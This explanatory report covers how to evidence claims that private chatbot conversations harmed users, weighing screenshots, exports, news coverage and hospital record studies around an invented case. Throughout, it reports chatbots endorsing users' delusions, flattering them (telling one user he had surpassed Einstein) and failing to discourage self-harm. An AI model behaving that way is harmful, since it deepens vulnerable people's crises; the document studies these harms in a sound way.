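# Documenting harm from private chatbot conversations: evidence standards and user privacy

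## What a harm claim asserts and what evidence it needs

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary written language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what text is likely to come next. People use them for work, study, company, advice and emotional support. Mills Rodrigo reported in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026) that OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

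Since 2025, users, relatives and clinicians have reported that long conversations with chatbots fed delusions, suicidal crises, violence and bad medical decisions. Some families have sued. Cases involving delusions are often called "AI psychosis". *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) treats the term as a provisional description rather than a diagnosis.

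A harm claim is a statement that a conversation with a chatbot hurt someone or contributed to hurting them. The main evidence is usually a transcript, which is the text of one or more conversations between a user and a chatbot, whoever holds the copy. Users can normally read their conversations in their accounts, and the firm that runs the chatbot stores its own records, called company-held logs. Anyone else has to get a copy from the user or the firm.

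### The case of M.

M. is an invented 34-year-old. Over six weeks, M. exchanges 4,000 messages with a chatbot, stops sleeping and enters hospital with delusions. M.'s sister posts screenshots of the conversation online.

In medical terms, what happened to M. is an adverse event, a harmful occurrence after exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. Most people who see the screenshots will conclude that a chatbot made M. ill and is doing the same to others. That stronger conclusion combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

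| Claim | Stated for M. | Evidence that would establish it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exchange took place | The chatbot sent M. the replies in the screenshots | A complete transcript of known provenance (where it came from and what anyone has done to it since), matched against company-held logs | M. and the company |
| This chatbot tends to respond in this way | In conversations like M.'s, this chatbot often endorses delusions | Repeated tests of the same version of the product, under conditions like M.'s | The company, and outside testers in part |
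| This person was harmed | M. had delusions, lost sleep and needed hospital care | A clinical examination and its records, with accounts from M. and people close to M. | Clinicians, M. and the family |
| The chatbot contributed | Without the conversations M. would have stayed well, or fallen ill later or less severely | A dated transcript beside a dated medical history, with other causes examined | Nobody holds all of it |
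| Such harm is common, or commoner than it would be without chatbots | Many users fall ill as M. did, and more than would have done so anyway | A count of cases, the number of users they came from, and a comparison rate | The company for users, health services for illness |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The screenshots may be genuine even if M. was already ill when the conversations began. A chatbot may harm someone with a reply it rarely produces. And proof that such harm is common would not show that it happened to M.

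### What would establish each claim

A screenshot is weak evidence that an exchange took place. MakeUseOf's *Why You Shouldn't Trust AI Chatbot Conversation Screenshots*, a consumer technology article, shows a real ChatGPT conversation beside a faked one and warns that there is no guaranteed way to tell whether someone has tampered with an image.

Even a genuine screenshot can mislead, because the person who took it chose what to include. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. One user pasted the same poetic description of a character into conversation after conversation, and the chatbot eventually replied, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Someone who saw only that reply would not know what the user had been pasting in.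 Cropping can also hide harm, because each reply may look benign while the whole conversation shows a person becoming psychotic. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) raises this problem with tests built on single prompts.

A complete transcript establishes what the user typed, but not whether it is true. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a troubled user in conversation with ChatGPT-5. The simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and reaching hospital, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively to these invented events. For some of the 19 people in the chat-log study, journalists had separately corroborated the events described in the logs. M.'s hospital admission could be checked in a similar way.

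Showing that a chatbot tends to respond in some way takes many conversations. For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had a range of models answer the same user messages. The original replies scored 86.2% for delusional behaviour, which includes endorsing a user's delusion. GPT-4o, the model behind most of those replies, scored 50.3% when rerun on the same histories. The researchers had expected a drop because they had picked these stretches for being harmful. An estimate based on the sister's screenshots would be too high for the same reason if she picked the worst replies out of 4,000 messages. The rerun score is still substantial, and it is much better evidence of a tendency than the original transcripts are.

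A test can also start from invented users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used 30 profiles, each pairing a psychiatric vulnerability with something the user wanted from the chatbot. The researchers ran each profile three times on each of nine chatbots, starting fresh each time, for a total of 810 conversations. Such results support claims about how often a chatbot responds in a certain way to a certain type of user.

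Those tests accessed the chatbots through an API, which lets other software call a model. M. presumably used an app, and a chatbot can behave differently in the two. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app showed more harmful behaviour than the API. The sample is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours).

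A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put identical questions to seven systems through both the app and the API. One test presents a personal dispute in two versions with the moral roles reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the writer's side in both versions 28.4 percentage points more often in the app than through the API.

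The length of a test conversation also affects the results. In the *DelusionEval* tests, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A 20-turn test may therefore understate how often a chatbot fails late in a conversation as long as M.'s.

Evidence that M. was harmed has to come mostly from outside the transcript. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that nobody can reliably infer a person's mental state from a transcript, because two users in very different states can write similar things. They add that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. The clinicians who admitted M. could examine M. directly, so their notes are the strongest evidence of what was wrong.

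The user and the family can each supply part of the remaining evidence. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 reports from affected people with 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognises being ill, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the second set of reports. One likely reason is that people who have lost insight have difficulty reporting it, though relatives may also report the more severe cases. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses appeared in 54.7% of first-hand reports and 8.9% of second-hand ones, but the form for relatives had no question about diagnoses. M.'s sister may have noticed changes that M. could not, but she may not know of an earlier episode that M. could report.

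Showing that the chatbot contributed requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. Dates help establish the order of events. If M. stopped sleeping before the conversations became intense, the lack of sleep might explain both the heavy use and the delusions. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people into intensive chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. They describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief, but she had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, so the causes were hard to separate even with the logs and a clinical examination. Doctors and drug regulators handle such cases with a causality assessment, a structured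 judgement of how likely it is that an exposure contributed to one person's adverse event.

Claims about how often harm occurs need a denominator, the number of people or conversations among which the harmful cases were counted. The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbot-related delusions, had collected almost 450 stories by June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo. People chose to send them in, which creates selection bias, the error that arises when observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, or how many users had similar conversations without harm. The 185 reports in the comparison above came from the same organisation, and the researchers present them as preliminary signal detection, a search for patterns in reports that suggest a possible new risk and call for investigation.

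Showing that harm is more common than it would be without chatbots takes further evidence, because people also develop psychosis without them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode each year. Among 10 million adult chatbot users, about 2,000 would then have a first episode each year even if chatbots had no effect, and hundreds of them might have striking transcripts. If researchers found 2,600 cases, chatbots might have caused the extra 600, or people at higher risk might be more drawn to chatbots.

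The company holds information relevant to nearly all of this: the logs, the model version, the hidden settings and the number of users. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes that companies have more detailed and longer-lasting access to conversations than users do, and that they decide what users can see. Outsiders can sometimes get these records through the courts. In the EU, a regulator can also approve vetted researchers to receive non-public platform data.

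### Why private chats are harder to document than public posts

People also fake public posts, but other people can check those. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes a fake screenshot of a tweet under the name of Nobuo Kishi, a special adviser to Japan's prime minister, which the Russian embassy in the UK shared as real. Anyone could look for the tweet on Kishi's account, but only M. and the company can look up M.'s conversation.

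A sceptic also can't settle a harm claim by asking the chatbot the same thing again, because language models pick their words partly at random and the answer can change from one run to the next. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues repeated benchmark questions in fresh chats in the apps, pairs of runs were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. Most of those questions had fixed answers, and an open conversation about a person's beliefs leaves far more room for variation.

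A chatbot's answers also depend on who is asking, since it can store facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people put questions to ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts, and asked the same questions through the API with no user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time in people's accounts. If the sister typed M.'s messages into her own account and got sensible replies, that would be poor evidence that M. had got sensible replies too.

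Companies add hidden instructions (system prompts) before the user's message. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to imitate the apps by adding publicly circulating versions of these prompts to their API tests. The average accuracy gap between app and API only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Outsiders cannot confirm which version of a model produced a given reply in an app.

The model may have changed or been withdrawn by the time anyone investigates. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the API and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August 2025, but roughly the reverse by October under the same model name. Nobody can now repeat their API tests on the same endpoints. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives shutdown dates of 17 February 2026 for the GPT-4o endpoint they used and 23 July 2026 for the ChatGPT-5 one. In the app, OpenAI withdrew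 GPT-4o, restored it after users complained, and then retired it on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Old conversations now continue on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If M. had talked to GPT-4o, reopening the conversation and typing another message would test a different model.

Finally, a private conversation can contain details about other people. M. may have written about the sister's marriage, a colleague's drinking or a neighbour's supposed plot, and none of these people agreed to appear in a transcript that researchers, lawyers or strangers might read.

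### Checking a transcript and protecting its author

The details that let an investigator check a transcript are often the ones that reveal who wrote it. Dates, places, names and the full run of messages tie the conversation to a hospital record or a known event, but they also make re-identification (working out who a person is from data meant to hide it) easier. De-identification, which removes or alters such details, therefore makes the transcript harder to check.

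*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,242,109 user messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. At that rate, if M. wrote half of the 4,000 messages, nearly 700 of M.'s messages would contain personal information. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites analyses that found health conditions, locations and passport numbers in public collections of chats. Deleting obvious identifiers does not solve the problem, because small clues add up over many turns and can make personal information easier to infer, even when users do not mean to reveal it (*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, 2026).

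The *DelusionEval* team faced this conflict. They released stretches of up to 20 messages, after software and then eight people had removed identifiers, but withheld longer ones because they could not reliably de-identify them. Their finding that chatbots behave worse after hundreds of earlier messages therefore rests on data that other researchers cannot inspect. In the comparison of 185 reports, the Human Line Project removed identifiers before sharing the reports and gave the researchers no contact details. This protected the people who had written in, but it meant the researchers could not ask them follow-up questions or confirm a diagnosis.

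One way to ease the conflict is to let a few people check a transcript without publishing it. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues propose data donation, in which patients give informed, voluntary consent to share their own chat histories with researchers. The researchers would link the transcripts to health records, store names separately and strictly limit access. M. could hand over all 4,000 messages, and researchers could compare them with the hospital's dates inside a secure system and publish only their findings. M. would have to be well enough to understand the request before agreeing, and the people M. had written about would still have no say.

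## Weighing news stories, social media posts and clinical records

Most people with a view about chatbots and mental health have read a news story, a post like the one M.'s sister wrote, or a headline about a study of hospital records, but not a complete transcript. Each source has its own selection bias, so anyone generalising from a set of cases needs to know how those cases came to be included.

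### How a case reaches the public

Before a case like M.'s can appear in a newspaper, several people must notice it, document it and pass it on, and cases can be lost at every step.

| Step | What helps a case through | Cases that tend to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone connects the harm with a chatbot | A sudden, severe change that other people see | Lost sleep, isolation, people who live alone |
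| Someone obtains the conversation | Access to M.'s phone or account | Deleted chats, locked phones |
| Someone makes it public | A willing user or family | People who feel ashamed or fear for their jobs |
| The post spreads | A striking screenshot | Harm that built up over weeks of ordinary-looking replies |
| A lawyer takes the case | Serious injury or death, a young victim, good records | Milder harm, people with a long history of illness |
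| A news outlet runs the story | A named person, documents, a lawsuit | Most of what is left |

The losses near the top of the table are probably the largest. Morrin and colleagues point out that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people can occur even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Few people would sue or call a reporter about these problems. Shame keeps other cases private. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, recalls his embarrassment at having believed ChatGPT's claim that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Another man, James, gave only his middle name because he feared trouble at work. Both men spoke to a reporter, but presumably others in their position refuse.

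Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project, which collects such stories, in March 2025, while a relative was in hospital after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, reports that Brisson looked for people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit, and sent questionnaires to more than 100 of them. Brisson told NPR that he sent about 25 messages in the first week and received about 10 replies, six of which described a death or a hospital stay. These replies may overrepresent severe cases, because everyone he contacted had already posted in public and those with the worst experiences may have been the most eager to answer. If none of the roughly 15 people who didn't reply had a death or hospital stay to report, the share among everyone contacted that week would be about 24%.

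News coverage then brings in more cases. James was still trying to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read about Brooks in the *New York Times*, recognised his own situation and contacted the group. In a story carried by the Pulitzer Center, a man called Jim came across an article about the group months after a crisis involving the chatbot Grok. Publicity can therefore raise the number of known cases without any increase in the number of people harmed. In drug and vaccine monitoring, this effect is called stimulated reporting.

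One person can also appear in several collections. Brooks received one of Brisson's questionnaires, became the project's first employee, told his story to the press and sued OpenAI in November 2025. The project had referred him to the legal organisation Tech Justice Law. Its director, Meetali Jain, estimates in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) that around 250 people have contacted the organisation about chatbot harms since May 2024. Adding those 250 to the project's almost 450 stories would count an unknown number of people twice. Academic studies also draw on the same people. According to Mills Rodrigo, the research on 19 users' chat logs relied in part on the project.

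This overlap makes agreement between sources weaker evidence than it seems. Men make up roughly 80% of the people who contacted Jain, and they also outnumber women in the project's collection. This could be because men are at greater risk, because they use chatbots more, or because the two organisations are partly hearing from the same people.

### What news coverage contains

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News, screened the first 100 results for each query, and kept 71 articles in English or French that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to chatbot use. The articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026 and covered 36 cases. Two coders recorded what each article reported, without trying to establish whether it was true.

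Suicide death was the most common outcome, reported in 35 of the 61 articles for which the coders recorded an outcome. Psychiatric hospital admission was second, with 12 articles. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. Of the 45 articles for which the coders recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

These figures count articles, although the paper's abstract refers to the 61 as "cases". If ten outlets cover the same suicide and ten hospital admissions get one article each, suicide accounts for half of the articles but only one of the eleven cases. A case that leads to a lawsuit can generate new articles with every filing, which increases its share of the total. Anyone who wants the share of cases would have to count them from the dataset published with the paper.

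The search terms may also have skewed the results towards deaths. Besides a broad main query, the researchers ran five narrower ones, two of which contained the word "suicide". The only narrow query that named Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, paired it with "suicide". This may partly explain why 8 of the 10 articles about Character.AI reported a suicide death.

Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, family testimony in 8, legal complaints in 7, and police or medical documents in only 1. The typical story therefore has some evidence that an exchange took place but very little about the person's condition. Of the 71 articles, 38 did not make clear whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only 4 mentioned any alternative explanation. Some of these people may have had a history of mental illness that the reporter didn't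 know about or the family preferred not to disclose.

Chung and colleagues suggest that lawsuits attract coverage because they give journalists a structured story, identifiable parties and documents, sometimes including transcripts. Those documents are useful, but a complaint is one side's argument, and the lawyers writing it choose which messages to quote. Journalists were often careful about this, using "alleged" as their usual wording in 33 of 61 articles and writing that a chatbot "caused" the harm in only 5.

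### How many deaths would happen anyway

Because so many of the stories are about suicide, it helps to know how many chatbot users would die by suicide in a year if chatbots had no effect. Multiplying the number of users by a background suicide rate gives a rough estimate.

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product lead. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, a World Health Organization figure quoted by Fortune (2025). In a world of about 8.2 billion people, the calculation is:

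- 720,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 8.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year
- 1.2 billion users × 8.8 per 100,000 ≈ 105,000 deaths a year

That is about 2,000 a week, and most of those people would leave behind a recent conversation with ChatGPT. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated 1,500 a week by assuming that a tenth of the people who die by suicide were users.

The estimate is crude because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. They include few young children, who very rarely die by suicide, and they are spread unevenly across countries with different suicide rates. But even at half the global rate, the total would exceed 50,000 a year.

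Against that background, neither the 36 cases in the news articles nor several thousand similar ones could show that chatbots increase suicide. The calculation doesn't show that chatbots are safe either. If they raised the suicide rate among users by 1%, about 1,000 more people would die each year, far more than the press has reported, but nobody could detect a rise or fall of that size from the total.

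The same reasoning applies to timing. Chung and colleagues' coders found 20 articles in which the crisis came within 48 hours of chatbot use. This timing is weak evidence of a connection if the person used a chatbot every day, because any crisis would then have come within 48 hours of use.

Suicidal thoughts that people share with chatbots also need to be compared with how common such thoughts are in the population. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. At that rate, about 126,000 of a million users that age would have such thoughts within a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would type them into one. OpenAI's published rates of conversations about suicide, which come from logs the company holds, need a similar comparison.

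### What an anecdote can establish

Individual stories are still useful, because a single genuine transcript can prove that something is possible even if the total number of conversations is unknown. If a company claimed that its chatbot always directs suicidal users to help, one authentic conversation in which the chatbot failed to do so would refute the claim.

A detailed story can also suggest a mechanism, such as a chatbot turning a user's reason for doubt into a reason for belief. When Brooks objected that someone who had not finished high school could hardly be making mathematical discoveries, ChatGPT replied that this was probably an advantage because it gave him a unique perspective. Jain describes a similar pattern with a client, Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old cybersecurity worker who came to believe that he had found a way to bend time. She says that when he repeatedly expressed doubts,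 ChatGPT assured him that he had surpassed Einstein. These two accounts come from people suing OpenAI, but researchers could test for the pattern by writing a similar doubt into many simulated conversations and counting how often each chatbot argues the user out of it.

Finally, anecdotes can point to possible harms worth investigating. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their hospital's records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. One psychologist there had reported seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. The records search may well have found some of these seven patients, so it is not fully independent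 confirmation of that report.

Published collections of anecdotes need checking item by item. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review presented as a synthesis of cases, includes two entries that are not patients, an expert letter (case 21) and a literature review (case 22).

### What clinical records add

Clinical records cover people whose families never contact a reporter, and a search of a whole health service's records covers a known number of patients. Clinical records also contain information that a chat log may lack. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in the illness, not the primary cause. Someone who saw only the chatbot agreeing with the patient's delusions could easily have blamed it for the whole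 illness.

Two studies have searched records on a large scale. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025), a Danish study, looked for any kind of psychiatric harm. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the Vanderbilt search, which looked only for psychosis.

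| | Olsen and colleagues | Bergson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Health service | Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt University Medical Center |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Patients left after the search | 126 with a note mentioning chatbots | 73 with a relevant mention of AI and a diagnosis of psychosis |
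| Patients counted | 38 with possible harm | 28 whose chatbot use worsened psychosis |
| Share of all patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

The Danish team searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings generated with ChatGPT. Two researchers separately read the 181 matching notes and settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 38 patients with possible harm, 11 had delusions, 6 had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and 5 had eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their symptoms or ease loneliness.

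Others have misreported these results. Fortune (2026) wrote that chatbots had relieved loneliness in only 32 of nearly 54,000 patient records. Those 32 included several other constructive uses, and are more naturally compared with the 38 possible harms found in the same notes. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), stated that chatbot use had "directly led" to worse mental health. Aarhus University's *New research*, the announcement from the researchers' own institution, says that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

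At Vanderbilt, two raters sorted the 73 patients into three groups. In 17 cases the AI use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. In 28, AI featured in a delusion but the notes recorded no chatbot use. In the remaining 28, using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse. The raters agreed on 86.1% of their classifications, and a third researcher decided the rest. A person can believe that an AI is spying on them without ever having talked to one, so counting the second group as cases of chatbot harm would have doubled the total to 56.

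Of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than in the other groups (3 of 17 and 8 of 28). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, clinicians may look harder for a trigger when psychosis is new, and so write more about the chatbot.

People who have a first psychotic episode may also have had earlier psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 with a first episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. News stories often feature people with no known psychiatric history, who seem to be a minority among these patients.

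The Danish percentage is about five times the Vanderbilt one, mostly because it covers more kinds of harm. The 11 Danish patients with delusions amount to 0.02% of the total, which is much closer to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. In the Vanderbilt study, only patients diagnosed with psychosis could count as cases, but the denominator includes everyone who received mental health care. If, for illustration, 5% of those patients had psychosis, the share among patients with psychosis would be about 0.26%, 20 times higher. Bergson and colleagues say that their estimate converges with OpenAI's published rate of possible psychosis or mania, but that rate describes users in a single week. Neither record study can measure the risk for a chatbot user, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots.

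### Missed cases and rising counts

Both studies suffer from ascertainment bias, which means that some cases are more likely than others to be noticed and written down. The Danish clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and only 126 of 53,974 patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned one. In an American Psychological Association survey described in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% of US psychologists reported that their patients use AI. The figures come from different countries, and one counts patients while the other counts psychologists, but the gap is so wide that most chatbot use is probably never recorded in the notes. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may not reveal what they told it.

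Both searches could easily miss M. Neither would find the note if the admitting doctor wrote that M. had been awake for days, was always on the phone, and felt chosen for a mission. The Danish search would also miss a note that mentioned only "AI" or named a less popular chatbot. At Vanderbilt, a patient who became suicidal after talking to a chatbot but was not psychotic could not be counted.

Neither study includes people who went to another service, never sought help or died before reaching care. News coverage has roughly the opposite gap, since more than half of the articles with a recorded outcome concerned suicide deaths. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, believes his team found only a small fraction of the cases. That is plausible, though records can also produce false cases. A clinician who has read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot for a relapse that would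 have happened anyway, and the researchers worked from the notes and had no transcripts to check them against.

Staff awareness also affects trends in recorded harm. Danish clinical notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent over the study period, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase in recorded harm to staff knowing more about the technology. If a hospital treated 100 patients harmed by chatbots every year, and staff recorded 5% of these cases one year and 20% the next, the count would rise from 5 to 20 even though the amount of harm hadn't changed.

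The same doubt applies to the timing of the Vanderbilt cases. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so we would expect 16 cases in them if cases were spread evenly. The model, which had a reputation for flattering users, might explain the excess, but chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians were hearing more about AI psychosis. Bergson and colleagues accept that their study design can't establish the cause.

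A hospital could remove much of this uncertainty by asking every patient the same questions at admission. The case report on the substance-induced psychosis suggests asking which chatbots the person uses, for what purpose, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. If the count then rose from one year to the next, it would be much harder to attribute the increase to staff paying more attention.

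## Preserving a transcript and checking that it is genuine and complete

M. may delete the conversations out of shame, and M.'s sister may have kept only the screenshots she posted. Suppose M. used ChatGPT, is now recovering, and agrees to let the family preserve the full record. Preserving it does not commit M. to showing it to anyone.

### Steps for M.'s family

First, nobody should delete anything. ChatGPT keeps ordinary and archived chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company keeps some deleted chats longer for security or legal reasons, as it did under a 2025 court order described in OpenAI's response to the *New York Times*, but a family can't count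 on that. If M. has already deleted something, a lawyer has a few weeks at most to send OpenAI a formal request to keep the records (a data preservation notice).

The family should also leave the account open and add no new messages. Closing the account starts the same 30-day period, and new messages would mix later material into the record.

Retention rules differ between chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic kept deleted Claude chats for 30 days, and longer if its safety systems had flagged them. Google automatically deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default. A family should save a copy of the company's current retention page along with the transcript.

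Second, M. should export the whole account, because earlier conversations can shape later replies. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains how. M. requests the export in the settings. The download link can take up to seven days to arrive and expires after 24 hours. A user who can't sign in can apply through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. People with Business, Enterprise or Healthcare accounts can't export their own chats and have to ask whoever runs the workspace, often an employer.

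The download is a ZIP file containing a viewer that opens in a web browser and the conversations in JSON, a plain-text format that software can read. OpenAI says large histories may arrive as several numbered files, so the family should check that no number is missing. They should then search for a few conversations that M. remembers. The download will not include deleted chats, and it probably won't include temporary chats, which OpenAI says never enter the history unless the user saves them.

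The JSON files can also contain messages that the app doesn't display. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a third-party guide to export files, describes each conversation as a branching structure. Editing a message or asking for another reply creates a new branch, and the app displays one branch at a time. An investigator might find that M. asked for five versions of a reply before the chatbot endorsed a delusion, which no screenshot would show.

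Third, the family should write down what the files may lack: the export date, whether M. used the app or the website, the model names, the settings, M.'s saved memories (facts the chatbot stores about a user) and M.'s custom instructions (standing requests that a user writes for every conversation). Memories change, so a list made today may differ from the one that shaped a reply six weeks ago. ChatGPT sometimes lists under a reply the memories, past chats or instructions that contributed to it. These lists are worth photographing for the most important replies, though OpenAI warns that they may be incomplete.

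The transcript also needs a note of the time zone its timestamps use. Export files commonly give times in UTC, the international reference time, so a message that M. sent from Vancouver at 3 a.m. in winter would appear as 11 a.m. Someone who took that for local time could conclude that M. was sleeping normally.

Fourth, the family should make a hash of the ZIP file before anyone opens or edits its contents. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. M. can email the hash to a lawyer today without revealing anything about the conversations. If a researcher calculates the same hash from the file next year, the file has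 not changed since M. sent the email.

Someone who edits an export and then hashes it gets a valid hash of a forgery, so a hash does not show that the file was genuine or complete when it was hashed. A hash establishes a date only if someone independent received it on that date. A hash stored beside the file is almost useless because anyone who alters the file can replace the hash too. Two unaltered exports of the same account will usually have different hashes, because even a small difference in dates or settings changes the hash, so an investigator comparing them has to compare the text.

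Fifth, the family should keep an unedited copy of the original ZIP file, preferably encrypted and on a separate drive, and use another copy for all reading and searching. They should also keep OpenAI's email about the export. Mail systems usually add a digital signature to outgoing messages, so the email can help show that OpenAI supplied an export on that date, though not what the export contained.

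### How the forms of evidence compare

The same reply could appear in the sister's screenshots, a link to a shared chat, M.'s export and OpenAI's logs, but some of these are easier to falsify than others.

| Form | How easily someone could falsify it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Very easily, by editing the image or the page on the screen | Everything outside the frame, often including the date and model |
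| Shared link | With difficulty, because the company's own site displays the text, though the user decides how much to share | Later messages, memories and usually the user's name |
| Account export | Easily, because it consists of ordinary text files | Deleted chats, probably temporary chats, and the company's hidden instructions |
| Company-produced logs | The user can't alter them; the company could, at serious legal risk | Anything the company has deleted or nobody asked for |

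A shared link is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, because anyone can open it and see the text on the company's site, provided the address really belongs to the company. A user can still easily mislead people with one. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link from a personal account shows a snapshot of the chat, and that the user may be able to share a single reply without the messages that led to it. The link stops working if the user deletes the original chat.

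Claude's links also show a snapshot, and they leave out files the user attached, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. If M. had attached a 40-page theory to a Claude chat, readers would see the chatbot's praise but not the theory. Anthropic advises users to treat a shared chat as public, because archiving services may keep copies after the user turns the link off. A link is therefore a poor way to let somebody check a conversation as sensitive as M.'s.

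If the chats are still in the account, M. could instead sign in on an investigator's computer and open them there, so that the investigator can compare them with the export. Checking all 4,000 messages would take a long time, but the investigator could check a random sample. If someone had altered 200 messages, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The same sample would miss a single altered message more than 98% of the time, so the investigator should also check every message the harm claim depends on.

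Outsiders mostly obtain company-produced logs through legal proceedings. In April 2026, for example, a judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who said he was a danger to her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Police can also find conversations by searching a phone. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) cites a count of 12 public court cases in two years that involved chatbot conversations, and notes that the real number is probably higher.

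### What would prove that the company's system produced the text

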